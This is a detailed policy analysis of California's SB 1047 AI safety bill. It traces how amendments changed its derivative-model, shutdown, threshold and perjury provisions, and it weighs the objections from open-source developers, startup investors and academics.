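SB 1047's final wording is more complicated than a rule that shifts responsibility from the original developer to the firm doing the fine-tuning once it spends $10 million.

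Suppose company A trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, for just over $100 million, and publishes the weights. Company B downloads the model and fine-tunes it. A criminal uses B's version to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. At the price A paid, $1 million buys about 10^24 operations, so $3 million would buy B about 3 × 10^24 operations and $12 million would buy about 1.2 × 10^25.

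Under the April text, the amount of modification made no difference. Both versions were derivatives, and A, as the original developer, had the duty to guard against their misuse. B had no matching duty.

Under the final text, B became the developer of a new covered model only if its fine-tuning passed two thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. A $12 million project passes the cost threshold but not the computing one, so it produces a covered model derivative for which A remains responsible. At these prices, B would have to spend about $30 million before it became the developer. If computing had become three times cheaper since A trained the model, however, $12 million would buy 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and B would have all the duties of a developer.

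The $3 million project shows an apparent drafting mistake. The final definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, B's cheaper version was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless B had also combined it with other software. A's tests would still have had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost. The Attorney General could also have argued that A's original model had "materially enabled" the attack.

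| B's fine-tuning | Who had the duties under the April text | Who had them under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | A | Probably A, because its own model was still covered |
| $12 million, at A's prices | A | A |
| $12 million, after prices fall by two-thirds | A | B |

To hold A liable, the Attorney General would have had to show that it had broken one of these duties, for instance by releasing the model without reasonable care. The bill also left in place other laws under which B and the criminal could be held responsible. Still, the $10 million condition would have helped B much more than A, because it freed small fine-tuners from the bill while the company that had published the weights stayed responsible for modifications it could not control.

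### Full shutdown

*California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Benesch, described SB 1047's shutdown duty as a "kill switch" on 15 February, eight days after the bill was introduced.

The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not specify which person, though a sympathetic reader would have assumed it meant the developer. Read literally, it required developers to be able to shut down copies on strangers' computers, which nobody can do once other people have downloaded the weights.

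The June text replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This wording was probably meant to describe open-weight models, which developers usually offer to everyone on the same terms, but a volunteer programmer might not have realised that. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient.

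The Assembly committee wrote a shorter definition, which covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran a model and leave the model alone, and it told open-source developers that they could "rest easy". But the phrase about control applied only to derivatives. A careful lawyer could argue that a downloaded copy was itself a derivative, and so outside the duty, but this was not obvious from the wording. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, repeated the new definition next to the phrase "kill switch" in its summary of the bill.

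The final text limited the shutdown duty to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and to derivatives under the same control. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters still had a related duty. If a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the company had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. This could have affected a big company running an open-weight model in a rented data centre, but not a researcher running one on a few machines.

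### The objections and the replies

The coalition that organised open-source opposition to SB 1047 was older than the bill. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. Its founding members included the Linux Foundation, Stability AI and Hugging Face, which runs a main website for sharing open models. The Alliance publicly objected to SB 1047 in May 2024. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, the Alliance said its concerns remained and predicted "undue burdens" on open-source development, less access to advanced models for startups and more dependence on proprietary systems.

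The September statement does not mention the amendments or any specific clause, so it does little to show whether better drafting could have won the coalition over. An organisation founded to promote open models would have had reason to object to any rule that made releasing them riskier.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also campaigned against the bill. After the veto, Andrew Ng thanked him in the newsletter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) and claimed that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised.

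A separate online letter titled *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom for a veto, had 228 signatories by 16 September. They included Yann LeCun of New York University, several Berkeley professors, startup founders, investors, and staff of Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generation models. The signatories predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" but, like the AI Alliance, did not name a provision that would do so.

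Some signatories were more precise in their attached comments. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at NVIDIA, pointed out that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have trained. He wrote that the bill would make it "far too risky for them to make models open weights". Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models". Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare company Tulip Trials, wrote that his firm could not do its work without open models. Danielle Fong, another chief executive, objected that "reasonable care" was not clear enough.

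Defenders of the bill had answered two of the common fears in August. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document apparently from the sponsors, said that developers had no duty to shut down copies of open-weight models outside their control, and that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of computation was not a developer and had no obligations. Both statements match the final text. The summary also noted that the bill no longer contained any criminal penalty.

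These replies were accurate, but they mostly reassured people who download models, while Jain and Ganguli were worried about the people who upload them. For uploaders, the summary argued that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill gave them more clarity than they had without it. It also predicted that judges would ask whether an attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's model.

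That test would help a company whose model was no better than others already available. It would help much less if the company was the first to publish a model of a given ability, which is when open-source developers care most about the release. The bill's exception for publicly available information also did not cover information that people could get only from another covered model, so a second company could not excuse its own model by showing that the first company's model provided the same information.

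### Whom the threshold would have reached

No open-weight model available in the summer of 2024 seems to have met the definition of a covered model. In June the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of any kind had been trained with about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The committee thought it was possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

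Open-weight models were already approaching the bill's compute threshold. In July Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, then among the largest open-weight models in the world, and reported that training it had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the threshold. A successor trained with about 2.7 times as much computation would have crossed it, a much smaller jump than the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. If the bill had become law, Meta would probably have been the first open-weight developer to face its full duties, perhaps within one generation of models.

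SB 1047 fixed its training-cost threshold at $100 million, so a smaller group that used cheaper computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than that would have stayed outside the bill. Most open-source developers would therefore never have filed a document under it, but it would have affected them through the decisions of the few companies whose models they used.

Open-source developers' expected loss is indirect but real. A programmer who builds on Llama loses something if Meta stops publishing it, even if no law ever applies to the programmer.

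### Would companies still have released weights?

The final text allowed a company to publish an open-weight model after testing it and taking reasonable care, if the remaining risk was reasonable. The company had a good case for release if tests showed that the model could not help much with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, even after determined fine-tuning.

Several provisions would still have worried the company's lawyers. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk extended to derivatives, so the company had to judge versions that nobody had yet made. It had to take reasonable care that harm could be traced to the model and its derivatives, although people who download weights can remove identifying features. It could not use a licence to pass its liability to users, because the bill voided any contract term that did so. It also had to submit a statement of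 compliance every year for as long as the model stayed in public use, which a developer cannot end once thousands of people have saved the model.

Commercial incentives would also have discouraged companies from releasing model weights. A company that sells access to a model earns revenue that can offset its legal risk, and it can correct mistakes after release. A company that gives the weights away may earn little from them directly and cannot correct copies that others hold. It might decide against publishing even a fairly safe model if a lawsuit seemed possible. No company ever had to make this decision, so nobody knows how many would have stopped releasing weights. Meta objected to the bill, but a company's warnings about a bill it wants to defeat are poor evidence of what it would do if the bill became law.

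Clearer drafting could have reduced the worry about harmless models. The bill could have protected a developer that passed specified tests, or ended its responsibility once someone else had fine-tuned the model beyond a low limit. The second change would have had a drawback because, judging by the committee's figures, a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour.

No amendment could have removed the conflict over models that become dangerous after cheap modification. A company might be able to offer such a model safely through its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off, but have no safe way to publish the weights. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the law to prevent publication in that case. Opponents such as Ng thought this would certainly harm open research in order to prevent a speculative danger. Wiener's amendments dealt with most of what open-source developers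 feared for themselves as users and fine-tuners, but kept the duty that made publishing a powerful model risky.

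## Startup investors, liability and thresholds

Most startups build products on models that larger companies trained, so SB 1047's main duties would not have applied to them. Yet the most visible campaign against the bill came from startup investors.

Two firms led the startup investors' opposition. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm, which buys shares in many young companies and profits if a few of them become very valuable. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. Y Combinator gives new companies a small investment and some training in return for shares. About half of the companies it supported worked on AI, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter.

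### How investors organised founders

Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, but startups became vocal only around May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The new critics included partners at Andreessen Horowitz and developers who identified with "effective accelerationism", a movement whose supporters think nobody should fear or regulate AI. Wiener held a town hall on 30 May and a separate meeting with founders, and promised further changes to the bill.

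Between the Senate vote in May and the Assembly vote in August, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told founders on the firm's podcast to read the bill, call their Assembly member and post their objections online (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). He said that startups and investors felt "blindsided". Many founders may have been, but Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 and said that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he contacted about it.

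On 21 June, two days after Midha's interview, Y Combinator published a letter, signed by more than 140 founders, to the chairs of the two Assembly committees handling the bill. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech". According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the signatories' companies worked in fields such as healthcare and finance. Many of them were therefore probably customers of the large developers. Andreessen Horowitz also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that voters could send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

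In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, written after the veto, Andrew Ng thanked the people he thought had defeated the bill. He credited Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, with organising "significant community efforts", and Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, with organising his firm against the bill. Ng also named Chris Lengerich, founder of the Context Fund, who had published a long legal analysis of the bill and claimed to speak for California's scientific and startup community.

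On 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom for a veto in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The signatories were R Street, a think tank that favours limited government; the Context Fund; Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for startups; the technology groups Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom; and the regional business associations Bay Area Council and Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Only the Context Fund and Engine spoke mainly for startups. Chamber of Progress has corporate partners, though it says they have no vote on its positions.

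### Four provisions that changed

Investors objected most to the definition of a covered model, the certificates developers had to sign, the safety standard and the new regulator. Wiener had changed all four by the end of August.

| Provision | February text | June and July texts | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; regulator could change the computation figure from 2027 | Same two conditions; a different agency could change the computation figure |
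| Certification | Under penalty of perjury, for developers claiming that a model was safe enough to exempt | Under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of release | Annual signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a new board | No Division; the board remained |

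The bill's definition of a covered model gave startups their best reason to worry. As introduced in February, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but also any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks used to compare leading systems. Another clause covered models that scored lower on a particular benchmark but had similar general ability. The definition set no minimum cost, and the benchmarks depended on industry practice and standard-setting bodies. A small company that found a cheap way to match the leading models could therefore have fallen under the bill.

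On 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote in an open letter that he was considering changes to this definition after meeting people from startups, universities and the open-source community. By mid-June the bill included the $100 million condition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then let the regulator update the definition from 2027, so that the law would not have to keep a number chosen in 2024.

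That amendment created a new complaint. Y Combinator had objected that 10^26 operations might be a poor measure of risk as the technology changed, and Wiener cited the new power to change the threshold as part of his answer. Andreessen Horowitz then attacked the threshold as "arbitrary and shifting". A fixed threshold would have become outdated, but the power to change it left companies unsure whether the law would cover them in three years' time.

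The safety standard was also vague at first. A developer's safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a dangerous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the July text clarified only that the phrase did not mean certainty. Reasonable care, the negligence standard that replaced it in August, concerns how carefully a company behaved, while the earlier phrase could be read as requiring a promise about the result.

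The critics then objected to the new wording. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a comment on the founders' and researchers' *Open Letter* that companies would do "exactly what everyone else is doing" to avoid being sued, and would stop trying new safety methods. The final text partly supported his prediction, because a court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. But this was only one of four considerations, which also included how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

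The Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, would have had more power than its size implied. Under the February text it could issue safety standards, charge developers fees to cover its costs and add criteria that every safety protocol had to meet. Developers also had to follow its guidance. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng objected that an "unelected body" could change the requirements on a whim. When the legislature removed the Division in August, its power over the computation thresholds passed to the Government Operations Agency. On 27 August the eight organisations made a similar complaint about the agency, and added that the "average market prices of cloud compute" were hard to calculate because large customers negotiate private discounts. The pricing objection was fair for a company spending $90 million or $110 million, but it hardly mattered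 to one spending $20 million.

### Could founders have gone to prison?

The most widely repeated claim against the bill came from Y Combinator's letter, which said developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* made a similar argument and noted that perjury in California is punishable by up to four years in prison.

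The claim was wrong about every version of the bill. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath. If a founder tested a model and honestly certified that it could not help anyone build a weapon, and a criminal later used it to build one, the founder would not have committed perjury. But a founder who had seen alarming test results and certified that there were none could have gone to prison. In a public letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) compared the certificate to a tax return or a driving licence application, which people also sign under penalty of perjury.

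Wiener also overstated his case. He had told Politico in June that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison", but in his letter he accepted that people who intentionally lied to the government would be criminally liable.

Part of the confusion may have come from another provision. The February text exempted models that a developer had certified as safe, unless the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A company that failed to foresee misuse could therefore lose its exemption and face civil penalties.

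Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, conceded in the August letter that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He worried that officers would have to swear to judgements about how much harm a model might reasonably cause and the risk that its safeguards would fail. Honest experts disagree about both. He expected lawyers to tell their clients to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and uninformative. Large companies could afford this advice more easily than startups.

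The August amendments removed the perjury clause. The eight organisations did not mention prison in their letter at the end of that month, but they still wanted a veto.

### Were small startups covered?

A startup that spends $20 million on computing to train its own model would get 2 × 10^25 operations at the price used earlier for fine-tuning, $1 million for 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of the bill's threshold.

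The February text did not cover a startup's model if it performed far below the leading models. If the startup could reasonably expect similar performance, the model was covered despite its low cost, and the company had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. A company that could rule them out sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to carry out the full set of safety duties, follow the state's guidance and certify its compliance every year. A first violation could have cost up to 10 percent of the non-labour cost of developing the model, or $2 million if computing was the only such cost. Later violations could have cost $6 million each.

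The final text did not cover this model because its training used too few operations and cost $80 million less than the $100 million threshold. Even if the Government Operations Agency had cut the computation threshold to 10^25 in 2027, the cost threshold would still have excluded the model, because only the legislature could change it.

The investors' argument about moving thresholds is stronger if the startup spends its $20 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. At the assumed price, the startup would meet the final text's $10 million condition for fine-tuning but fall short of the required 3 × 10^25 operations. If the agency lowered that figure to 10^25, or if the price of computing halved, the startup would meet both conditions and take on all the duties of a developer. Very few startups fine-tune models on this scale, but those that do would have faced this risk.

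Andreessen Horowitz claimed much more than this. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" exceeded $100 million in training costs. His evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that amount without spending it on one model. He also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. According to the law firm Orrick's (2024) summary of the July text, a developer was someone who initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with the large amount of computation the bill specified. A programmer who made a small change was therefore not a developer. Andreessen Horowitz was right, however, that the July text had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added one.

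Ramaswamy predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, citing three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for training a model from scratch was more than three times as high, and none of the three models appears to have reached it.

Once the bill had a cost condition, falling computing prices would have removed models from its coverage. If prices halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $50 million and fall outside the bill. Midha argued that cheaper and more efficient training would soon bring many small developers' models under the bill, which made sense under the February text because it compared models by performance. R Street Institute's earlier open letter, *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, objected to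 the effect of falling prices, calling it "nonsensical" that one company would face regulation in perpetuity while a competitor training a similar model six months later might face none.

Engine (2024) made a more careful case. Its policy director, Nathan Lindfors, accepted that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies if it were in force that day. He thought startups would lose anyway, because they benefit from competition among many developers to offer good, cheap models and from open models that save them the cost of training their own. Officials might also raise the thresholds as the technology advanced, or lower them to regulate more companies, as had happened with the federal income tax.

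### New liability

Wiener told startups that SB 1047 added little to their legal risk. People harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the model had cost. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's main provisions, and Wiener wrote that such a suit was possible only if a developer failed to take the required precautions and a catastrophe followed.

The text was broader than that. The February version already let the Attorney General seek a court order over an imminent threat to public safety, and the final version also allowed penalties in that case. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill created new duties and remedies, including court orders to shut down or delete a model. A startup that had built its product on such a model could have lost it through no fault of its own.

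The firm's other argument was weaker. Ramaswamy wrote that existing liability was limited because contracts between developers and users generally prevent negligence claims for purely economic losses. But most of the people SB 1047 was meant to protect would not have been parties to those contracts, and deaths and damaged power stations are not purely economic losses.

### Why the investors fought the bill

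Some of the exposure was real, because the February text could have covered a cheap model that performed well, and until August no cost condition protected a startup that fine-tuned a model heavily. Investors also look further ahead than most founders do. A venture capital fund usually earns most of its profit from a few companies that become very large, so a rule that applies only to the largest developers may affect the very companies the fund hopes to own. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator already held stakes in OpenAI, whose future models the bill would almost certainly have covered.

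Direct exposure is a poor explanation for most of the campaign, because Y Combinator's letter, Midha's interview and Andreessen Horowitz's long letter all appeared after Wiener had added the $100 million condition. If the investors had been reacting mainly to the risk for small startups, they should have become quieter in June, but they became louder. However, founders may have heard about the bill late, and the perjury clause remained until August.

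Campaigners exaggerated some of the legal risk. The prison claim and the claim that any modification brought a company under the law made small companies feel threatened by rules that did not apply to them. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called the prison claim "flatly untrue" and accused Andreessen Horowitz of running a misleading campaign. Midha also called the bill "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use it to hold back smaller rivals, but Transformer found no large technology company that publicly supported it, and Google and IBM opposed it.

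Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote on the *Open Letter* that his firm had begun moving its offices out of California because of SB 1047. Wiener had already said that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. Quesnelle did not name a provision, so it is hard to tell whether he feared something in the bill or a false claim he had heard about it.

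The remaining explanation is opposition to any regulation of how companies develop models. In June, Midha said there should be "zero liability at the model layer" and that lawmakers should punish people who misuse models. In August, the eight organisations acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but said these could not fix the bill's "fundamental problem" of regulating development instead of misuse. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. Clearer definitions or lighter penalties could not have answered them, because each objection would apply to almost any state law requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

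This explanation fits Andreessen Horowitz and the established trade groups best. Wiener said on 1 July that he had received no detailed proposals from Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. He removed the perjury clause and the Division and softened the standard, yet the trade groups still asked for a veto and partners at Andreessen Horowitz signed the *Open Letter* in September. The explanation fits the Context Fund less well, because in April *Alternative to SB 1047* (Lengerich, 2024) had proposed disclosure rules modelled on the reports that public companies file with financial regulators, and a requirement that companies deploying AI on a large scale make their systems work with others.

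The motives of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter are the hardest to determine. They had less than 48 hours to consider it, and the letter's claim about prison would have alarmed anyone who had not read the bill. Many had a real interest in cheap models from large developers, and some probably disliked regulation in general. Nobody seems to have asked them again after an amendment removed the perjury clause in August, so it is unknown how that change affected the people it should have reassured most.

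## University researchers and the public computing cluster

Academics had less obvious reasons than investors to take sides on SB 1047. University models all fell below the bill's threshold, and the bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly for researchers' use. Yet professors were among the bill's best-known opponents and supporters.

Much of the argument became public in one week of August 2024. On 6 August Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published an essay in Fortune (2024) arguing that the bill, though well meant, would damage AI research and development across the country. The next day Newsom and the leaders of both houses received a letter of support from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who have both won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig,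 a Harvard law professor. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

In the same week, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) publicised a statement against the bill. Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses had signed it, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Researchers at Caltech also wrote a letter opposing the bill.

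Both sides were still collecting signatures in September. Three Berkeley computer scientists, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, headed the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto, though only nine of its 228 signatories described themselves as professors. About 80 people, nearly all academics, signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, and a third worked or studied at Berkeley. These numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the universities because each letter includes only people its organisers reached. Wiener admitted that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

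### The argument from dependence on open models

Opponents thought the bill would burden university laboratories it never mentioned. These laboratories can rarely afford to train a large model, so they study and modify models whose weights companies have published. Opponents argued that if SB 1047 made publishing weights legally risky, companies would publish fewer of them, and the laboratories would have fewer models to work with. Supporters had a different answer to each step of this argument.

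Academics on both sides of the bill said that open models helped research. Li wrote that open-source development was "vital to academia", which already had far less data and computing power than the large companies, and that students learn by studying open-weight models. Gonzalez added that open models were essential for AI safety research. The academics who supported the bill said that many of them worked with open- and closed-weight models every day and that open ones made some research easier.

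They could have added that the bill would not have withdrawn anything already published, so a class that used existing open-weight models would have lost nothing. Researchers would have lost out if they needed the most powerful open models of later years, for example to test what a new model can do with its safeguards removed. Those who signed the University of California statement knew that the bill spared current open-weight models, but they considered the "near-term carve outs" insufficient.

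The supporters disputed much of the second step, that developers would stop publishing weights. Li gave two reasons for expecting this. One was the shutdown duty, which she thought would make programmers fear that the models they built on might be deleted. She was mostly mistaken about this. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied nine days later that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception intended to let open-source developers comply. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same point in an open letter to Li, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The July wording was, however, less clear on this than the final text.

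Her other reason was liability. She argued that an original developer could not predict every use of its model and would become defensive if it were liable for misuse. The academics who supported the bill made the same point about existing negligence law as its other defenders. They also argued that liability would lead a company to withhold a model only if the company itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high.

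That last claim is too strong, because a company may also fear that a court will get the facts wrong. Suppose a company expects $5 million in goodwill from publishing a model it believes is safe, but sees a 1 percent chance of wrongly losing a $600 million case. Its expected loss is $6 million, so it keeps the weights private. One percent is probably far too high for an event as rare as a critical harm, but a company that gives a model away has so little direct revenue at stake that even a small legal risk could stop it from publishing.

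The supporters largely accepted the loss to the laboratories. They thought some future models would be too dangerous to publish, just as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a line of research is not worth its risks. Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could not take the model back. Bengio wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing more capable models, rather than leave the decision to whichever company was most reckless.

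For academics, the main question was whether future open models could help with mass-casualty weapons. Someone who expects that they could will see fewer releases as the purpose of the bill, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only a loss to research.

Li also worried that universities would one day develop covered models themselves. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold in 2024, but predicted that the bill would reach academia if public investment in AI caught up with private investment. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) in July that public or philanthropic organisations might also train covered models. Neither had an immediate case in mind, and a university would have had to spend more than $100 million training a single model for the bill to apply. Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power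 "or" a cost of $100 million, but by then the bill required both.

### What CalCompute offered

CalCompute, a proposed public cloud-computing cluster, was the only part of SB 1047 that promised researchers a direct benefit. In late March, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the cluster as a way to let a wider range of people take part in developing AI responsibly. The bill's sponsors later cited it in response to the charge that they were harming open research. *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to members of Congress, said the cluster was meant to give academics and open-source developers the computing power to work at the frontier, and noted that the sponsors' critics in Congress also supported it.

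The final text of SB 1047 provided for only a plan for the cluster, and only if a later budget act funded it. The bill itself provided no money, and the veto ended the plan as well. On 27 August, R Street Institute and seven other organisations asked for a veto and complained that the cluster was now "a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. This was harsh but close to the truth. The change probably did not influence their position, because none of the eight was a university body and they mainly objected to regulating model development at all. The legislature later revived the idea in a law that established CalCompute (Daily Bruin, 2026).

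The four laws compared earlier suggested that a safeguard is more likely to last if some group gains from it and will defend it. CalCompute could have given researchers such a stake in SB 1047, but there is very little sign that it did. The four professors did not mention CalCompute in their letter, nor did Bengio in his essay or the 80 academics who wrote to Newsom. Li did not mention it either, though she called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment."

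William Wang, a professor of AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Newsom that SB 1047 would divert resources from core academic programmes. He didn't say how, but the most likely explanation is the CalCompute cluster, because the state planned to associate it with his university.

Researchers had good reason to value open models more than a cluster. At the price used earlier, $1 million for 10^24 operations, a very generous $10 million computing grant would give a university group 10^25 operations. That is about a quarter of what Meta reported using to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which researchers could download without paying for the training. A cluster is also more useful to a laboratory that has good open models to run on it. Anyone who believed SB 1047 would stop companies from publishing weights would have thought CalCompute poor compensation, even with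 full funding.

Universities do campaign for state money when the sum is large and the benefit is clear. In 2026 the University of California sponsored SB 895, another of Wiener's bills, which would ask voters to approve a $23 billion bond for scientific research, according to the university's *UC sponsors SB 895 to place a $23 billion bond*. Faculty lobbied for it as well. In *CA Research Funding Clears First Legislative Hurdle*, an appeal by CUCFA, an organisation of the university's faculty associations, a professor from the Davis campus described meeting a legislator's aides. The comparison is loose, because the university's research was severely disrupted by then and the bond bill would fund research without imposing safety rules on AI developers. Still, it suggests that academics are willing to lobby for their own benefit and ignored CalCompute because it offered them too little.

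SB 1047 is therefore a weak test of whether a safeguard needs beneficiaries. The bill attracted committed academic defenders without giving them anything, which counts against the idea that only people who gain from a policy will defend it. But nobody tried funding the cluster, which might have softened opposition from people such as Li. Some opponents did want public money for research. The Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* suggested competitive grants for research on AI's problems and their possible solutions.

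### Belief and material interest

Researchers in similar positions often took opposite sides, which suggests that material interest doesn't explain the division. Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia opposed the bill, while Russell, the statistician Bin Yu and Hany Farid, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, supported it from the same university. At Santa Cruz, Xin Eric Wang signed the letter calling for a veto and the physicist Anthony Aguirre signed the one supporting the bill.

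Views on catastrophic risk fit the pattern better. The four professors wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that some could emerge within years. Bengio told TIME that he doubted companies would solve these problems while racing for market share. The University of California statement, however, called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and objected to how people forecast AI risk. After the veto, Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that legislators should base rules on science, not science fiction.

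This is only suggestive, for several reasons. Opponents of a bill have a reason to play down the danger it addresses, and supporters have a reason to play it up, so a letter for or against the bill is poor evidence of what its signatories believed beforehand. The academics who supported the bill admitted that their views on the risks differed. In her essay, Li, the most influential academic opponent, argued mostly about what academia and small developers would lose. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, but she did not call catastrophic risk imaginary.

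The two sides' interests were also unequal. The supporters included at least six law professors and two philosophers, who had no laboratories that depended on open models. Others worked on AI safety, and a law that required companies to test for catastrophic harm would have increased demand for their expertise. The supporting letter predicted that liability would encourage more research into evaluating and reducing risk. But many people choose to study AI safety because they already believe the risks are serious, so their beliefs cannot be separated from their interests.

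The amendments seem to have changed few academics' minds. The August amendments narrowed the shutdown duty, which addressed a fear Li had expressed earlier that month. Wiener said the bill now reflected the open-source community's concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Berkeley opponents still signed the veto letter in September, and Gonzalez continued to predict that the bill would "kill" open-source model development. He may have objected to the liability for publishing weights, which no amendment removed.

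### Ties that each side raised

Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* points out that Li had founded an AI startup valued at more than $1 billion and backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents. Fortune's note about her described her only as a computer scientist. This doesn't show that her investors influenced the essay, and a Stanford professor could easily hold the same views without them. But the connection was relevant to readers who took her to be speaking only for universities.

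Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, signed the veto letter as a professor at New York University. He was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which would probably have been the first publisher of open weights to face the bill's full duties.

The opponents made similar accusations with much less detail. Chris Lengerich of the Context Fund told Wiener in April that the bill's sponsors had "cherry-picked views from the people they've funded". He did not name these people or offer evidence of payments. Another signatory of the veto letter claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, also without naming any. A note beneath Bengio's essay in Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it, a modest but documented link on the supporters' side. Russell's letter identified him as the director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so readers could see his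 institutional interest in safety research.

These ties mattered because politicians relied on the professors' authority. Members of Congress who opposed the bill cited Li's essay in their August letter to Newsom, and he turned to her for advice on AI policy after the veto. Ng thanked Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians".

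## Members of Congress and the case for federal rules

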